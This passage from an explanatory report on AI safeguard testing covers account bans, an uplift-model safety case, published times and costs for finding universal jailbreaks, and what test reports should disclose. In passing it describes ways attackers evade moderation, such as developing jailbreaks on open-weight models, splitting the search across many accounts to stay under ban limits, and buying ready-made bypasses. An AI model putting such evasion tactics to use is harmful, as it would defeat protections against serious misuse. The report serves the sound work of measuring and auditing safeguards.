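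Finally, the estimate holds only if the attacker does all the work where the developer can see it. An attacker can instead develop the attack on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and then carry it over to the product. If half the work in the example can be done this way, and that half would have caused half the flags, the estimate falls to 125 accounts. Attacks rarely carry over perfectly, though, and if adapting this one to the product set off another 500 flags, the total would be 3,000 flags and 150 accounts.

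| Invented case | Flags on the product | Flags before a ban | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All work on the product | 5,000 | 20 | 250 |
| Half the work offline | 2,500 | 20 | 125 |
| Half offline, then 500 flags to adapt the attack | 3,000 | 20 | 150 |
| All work on the product, slow bans | 5,000 | 500 | 10 |
| Half offline, slow bans | 2,500 | 500 | 5 |

The estimate may also be too high from the start. An attacker who wanted to keep an account would work more cautiously than an exempt tester, and might take longer to succeed while triggering perhaps 1,000 flags.

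Bans are least effective against people who use an attack that somebody else developed, because the flags come from failed attempts during development. A finished bypass that evades the whole moderation stack sets off few flags or none, so a person who copies it from a forum may never come near the ban limit, at least until an offline monitor detects the bypass or a patch blocks it. Groups can also divide the search for a bypass among their members. If 250 people each set off 19 flags, they would produce 4,750 flags in total and nobody would be banned.

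AISI's inference is therefore sound for a person who works alone, has few accounts and develops the attack on the product. But the number of flags in a test is very weak evidence about an organised group or someone who buys a working jailbreak.

### From testers' hours to an estimate of risk

The most developed method for interpreting test results is the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that the purpose is to connect safeguard measurements to deployment decisions, so a developer can say in advance what result would be good enough.

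The method begins with a set of harmful requests that experts consider representative of one route to large-scale harm. Testers try to get the protected model to answer these requests, in any order. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. Each tester's results give a curve relating time spent evading safeguards to the number of requests answered.

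Clymer and colleagues measure bans separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks and their results become erratic. In the main test nobody is banned. Testers learn when they would have been banned, and the developer adds time to their score as a penalty, so they still have a reason to avoid being flagged. To decide how much time to add, a different team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the developer's identity checks. Experts then adjust that time to account for illegal methods that testers can't use. For example, if a new account takes two days to obtain and a tester would have been banned ten times, her score goes up by 20 days.

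The developer then combines the testers' curves, extrapolates them, and feeds the result into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. It rests on a simple idea, which is that safeguards reduce risk by making a harmful project take longer, and that some people give up before they finish. Let U(t) be the chance that an attacker succeeds after working for time t with an unprotected model, and S(t) the chance with safeguards on. If the attacker makes Q requests a day, and evading safeguards for r requests takes extra time E(r), then

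S(r/Q + E(r)) = U(r/Q).

In words, the attacker reaches the same chance of success as before, but later.

Here is an invented case. An attacker needs answers to 120 requests and can use three a day, so the project takes 40 days with an unprotected model and then has a 10% chance of success. The testers' results imply that getting 120 answers out of the protected model would take an extra 80 days, or 120 in total. Experts expect 20 such projects a year, and think that 30% of the people involved would persist for 40 days but only 5% for 120. The expected number of successes a year is

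20 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.6 without safeguards, and

20 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.1 with them.

The developer subtracts the number of successes expected if the model didn't exist. If that number were 0.04 a year, the protected model would add 0.06 successes a year. The developer would multiply this figure by the damage each success would do and compare the result with the level of risk it had decided to accept.

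Three steps in Clymer and colleagues' argument depend on how well the test matches the attackers' conditions. They have to assume that the tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones. They assume that the testers are properly motivated, more skilled on average than the attackers, and at least as well resourced and informed. They also assume that the separate test of bans doesn't overstate how long an attacker would need to replace an account.

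For all three assumptions, an error that makes attacking look too easy leads the developer to overestimate the risk, and one that makes it look too hard leads to an underestimate. In the invented case, if the testers needed 80 days only because they could read classifier scores, and an outsider would need 160, the true risk would be lower than the estimate and the developer would have been more careful than necessary. If instead the testers had no budget for jailbreaks that were for sale, and an attacker who bought one could finish the evasion in 20 days, the whole project would take that attacker 60 days. If 20% of attackers would persist that long, the expected number of successes would be 0.4 a year, four times the estimate.

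Privileged access is therefore an advantage in a safety case, even though it makes individual findings less representative. Clymer and colleagues would let testers search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets, with the resources a novice would have. They also accept that a test can be too cautious. If every estimate exaggerates the risk, developers will face unnecessary burdens and may stop taking the warnings seriously.

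One of the paper's adjustments is open to question. The hypothetical developer patches known jailbreaks every 24 hours in deployment, but during the test it also patches them after every three requests a tester gets answered. Clymer and colleagues consider this fair because experts judge that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day. But an attacker who expected a patch could ask as many questions as possible on the first day and save the answers for later. The assumption may still be roughly right, because many of the useful questions in a long project depend on what went wrong the day before, but it needs support from someone who knows that kind of project.

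Shared jailbreaks are the largest threat to the estimate. If a universal jailbreak becomes public, the extra time falls towards zero and the invented case returns to 0.6 successes a year. Clymer and colleagues therefore want testing to continue for as long as the model is deployed, with the developer correcting the safeguards or restricting access within a month of a warning. When they simulated a sudden failure of all safeguards with their example settings, the annual risk took three months to rise above the acceptable level because attackers still needed time to finish their projects. A response within a month was therefore fast enough. That reasoning fails for harm that takes only a few days or a few requests, and they leave such cases to future work.

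Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. The number of people who attempt such projects and how long they persist are expert guesses, and the final figure is proportional to the number of people who try. The example also covers only novices, so a favourable result wouldn't apply to a well-funded group. The model may be most useful for showing a developer which guess matters most. In the invented example, the estimate depends heavily on the share of attackers who would persist for 120 days, and more hours of testing would not make that guess more accurate.

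### Time to the first universal jailbreak

Many test reports don't estimate risk and give only the time testers took to find a universal jailbreak. The best-known figures come from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which compares two AI systems released six months apart. An expert using a publicly known vulnerability took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system. Finding one in the later system took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

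AISI does not name the systems or say what access the testers had for each figure. It says in general that developers give it API access to the models, in some cases before release or with safeguards that differ from the public version. Outsiders cannot tell whether the expert who took seven hours could see classifier scores or had read the design documents. An attacker without that help might have needed much longer, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer in any case.

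The figures also cover only two systems and one subject, biology. AISI found that other systems released at about the same time still fell to basic jailbreaks, and that safeguards were often much easier to get past for requests outside biology. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the leader of AISI's red team, gives times ranging from about 30 minutes to about five hours for jailbreaking recent models from different companies. The increase from minutes to hours shows what a determined developer achieved, not a trend for the whole industry.

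The later system is probably harder to break than the earlier one, even though there is only one time for each. If an expert has the same chance of success in every minute of work, and the two systems were equally hard to break, the later one would take at least 42 times as long only about 2% of the time. The size of the difference is much less certain. Under the same assumption about the expert's chance of success, a success after seven hours is compatible with an average time of anywhere from about two to about 280 hours (a 95% confidence interval).

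No figure from 2026 appears to continue AISI's biological series, but there are results for other subjects and measures.

| Tester and system | Subject | Access or method | Effort to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, earlier system of the pair | Biological misuse | API access, details not given | 10 minutes |
| AISI, later system of the pair | Biological misuse | API access, details not given | Over 7 hours |
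| AISI, GPT-5.5 | Cyber misuse | Version supplied by OpenAI | 6 hours |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 | Cyber misuse | Monitor reasoning, policy wording, live classifier labels | "Often" within hours |
| FAR.AI, Grok 4.5 | Several high-risk subjects | Known techniques, combined | About $58 |
| FAR.AI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Several high-risk subjects | Known techniques, combined | About $278 |
| FAR.AI, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Several high-risk subjects | Known techniques, combined | None found; cost put above $14,200 |

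The differences between rows don't give a rate of progress. The drop from seven hours to six for GPT-5.5 isn't necessarily a step back, because the two times are for different subjects. Developers have put more effort into biological safeguards, and harmful cyber requests are harder to separate from legitimate ones. The times for GPT-5.6 came from testers with a great deal of privileged access.

Hours also leave out much of what went into an attack. OpenAI writes that its private testing organisations have worked with it over many launches and build up their techniques over time, so a recorded time of six hours may follow years of practice. Working hours don't measure computing power either. OpenAI's own automated search for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of processor for AI work. If four people work together for six hours, a report could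 record the time as either six hours or 24.

Reports of the first success are also biased because they tend to omit the people who failed. Suppose three equally skilled testers attack a product. One succeeds after six hours, and the others give up after 40 hours each. The time to the first jailbreak is six hours, but the testers worked 86 hours in total for one success. The larger number is the better estimate of how long a typical attacker would need.

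FAR.AI's dollar costs avoid some of these problems because they include the price of automated attempts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes them as what an attacker would pay to reliably jailbreak each model. They are easy to compare with a budget, but they apply only to an attacker who already has software like FAR.AI's and the skill to use it. Random combinations produced 63 universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5, while half as many expert-guided attacks produced 385.

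The $14,200 figure for the two strongest models may also overstate the average cost of finding a jailbreak. It appears to be roughly what FAR.AI spent without success, and a failed search doesn't show that the average cost is higher than the amount spent. If every dollar had the same chance of finding a jailbreak, a $14,200 search would still fail 5% of the time on a model with an average cost of about $4,700. With that lower cost, the gap between the weakest and strongest models would still be very large, at about 80 times instead of the 245 times in the published figures.

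FAR.AI also concludes that attackers can choose their target, which hours of testing on a single product can't support. If one model refuses a request, an attacker can take it to another. The safeguards on the most capable model therefore matter mostly for the help that only that model can give, and how hard it is to get more common kinds of help depends on the model with the weakest safeguards.

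Readers should also check whether a figure in hours comes from a test of safeguards. In December 2026, The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved AISI's hardest simulated cyberattack in just over five hours. This was a capability test, which AISI ran without the usual safeguards or any human defenders on the network.

### What a test report must state

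To work out what a result means for real attackers, a reader needs to know the test conditions, but developers often publish only the conclusion. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra calls the model significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol and refers to rigorous internal and external testing, but doesn't say how many hours the testers spent. The table lists the minimum a report on a safeguard test should contain, with invented entries.

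| Item | Invented entry | What it lets a reader judge |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Launch configuration of 14 May, app only | Whether the result applies to the current product |
| Layers on | All layers in the final week; output classifier off before that | Whether a bypass beat the product or one part of it |
| Account enforcement | Bans suspended; normal limit 20 flags | Whether an attacker could have kept going |
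| Scores and monitor reasoning | Input classifier scores visible from day 6 | How much help testers had in finding the bypass |
| Documents | Content rules from day 11; no system prompt | Whether the result assumes a leak |
| Tester hours | 310 hours by four people; first universal jailbreak after 94 | How hard anyone tried |
| Queries | 42,000, of which 40,000 automated | Whether a person could do the same by hand |
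| Flags | 5,000 before the first universal jailbreak | How many accounts an attacker would lose |
| Control over publication | Developer may remove bypass details but not conclusions | Whether unfavourable results could be missing |

The entries for hours, queries and flags should cover failed attempts and testers who found nothing. They should give the total, which measures how thorough the test was, and the amount used before the first success, which is closer to what an attacker would need.

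A report should also include the conditions under which its conclusions stop applying. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings carry explicit assumptions and lapse automatically when one no longer holds. The report in the table could specify that its result lapses if the developer retrains a classifier or raises the ban limit above 20 flags.

Reports most easily omit the information in the last row. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. They recommend letting a company correct factual errors without giving it undue influence over the conclusions, and requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships with it. A veto over publication matters even if the developer never changes a report. If ten teams test a product, four break it and the developer releases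 only the other six reports, every published report may be accurate, but a reader who relied on them would still conclude that nobody had succeeded.
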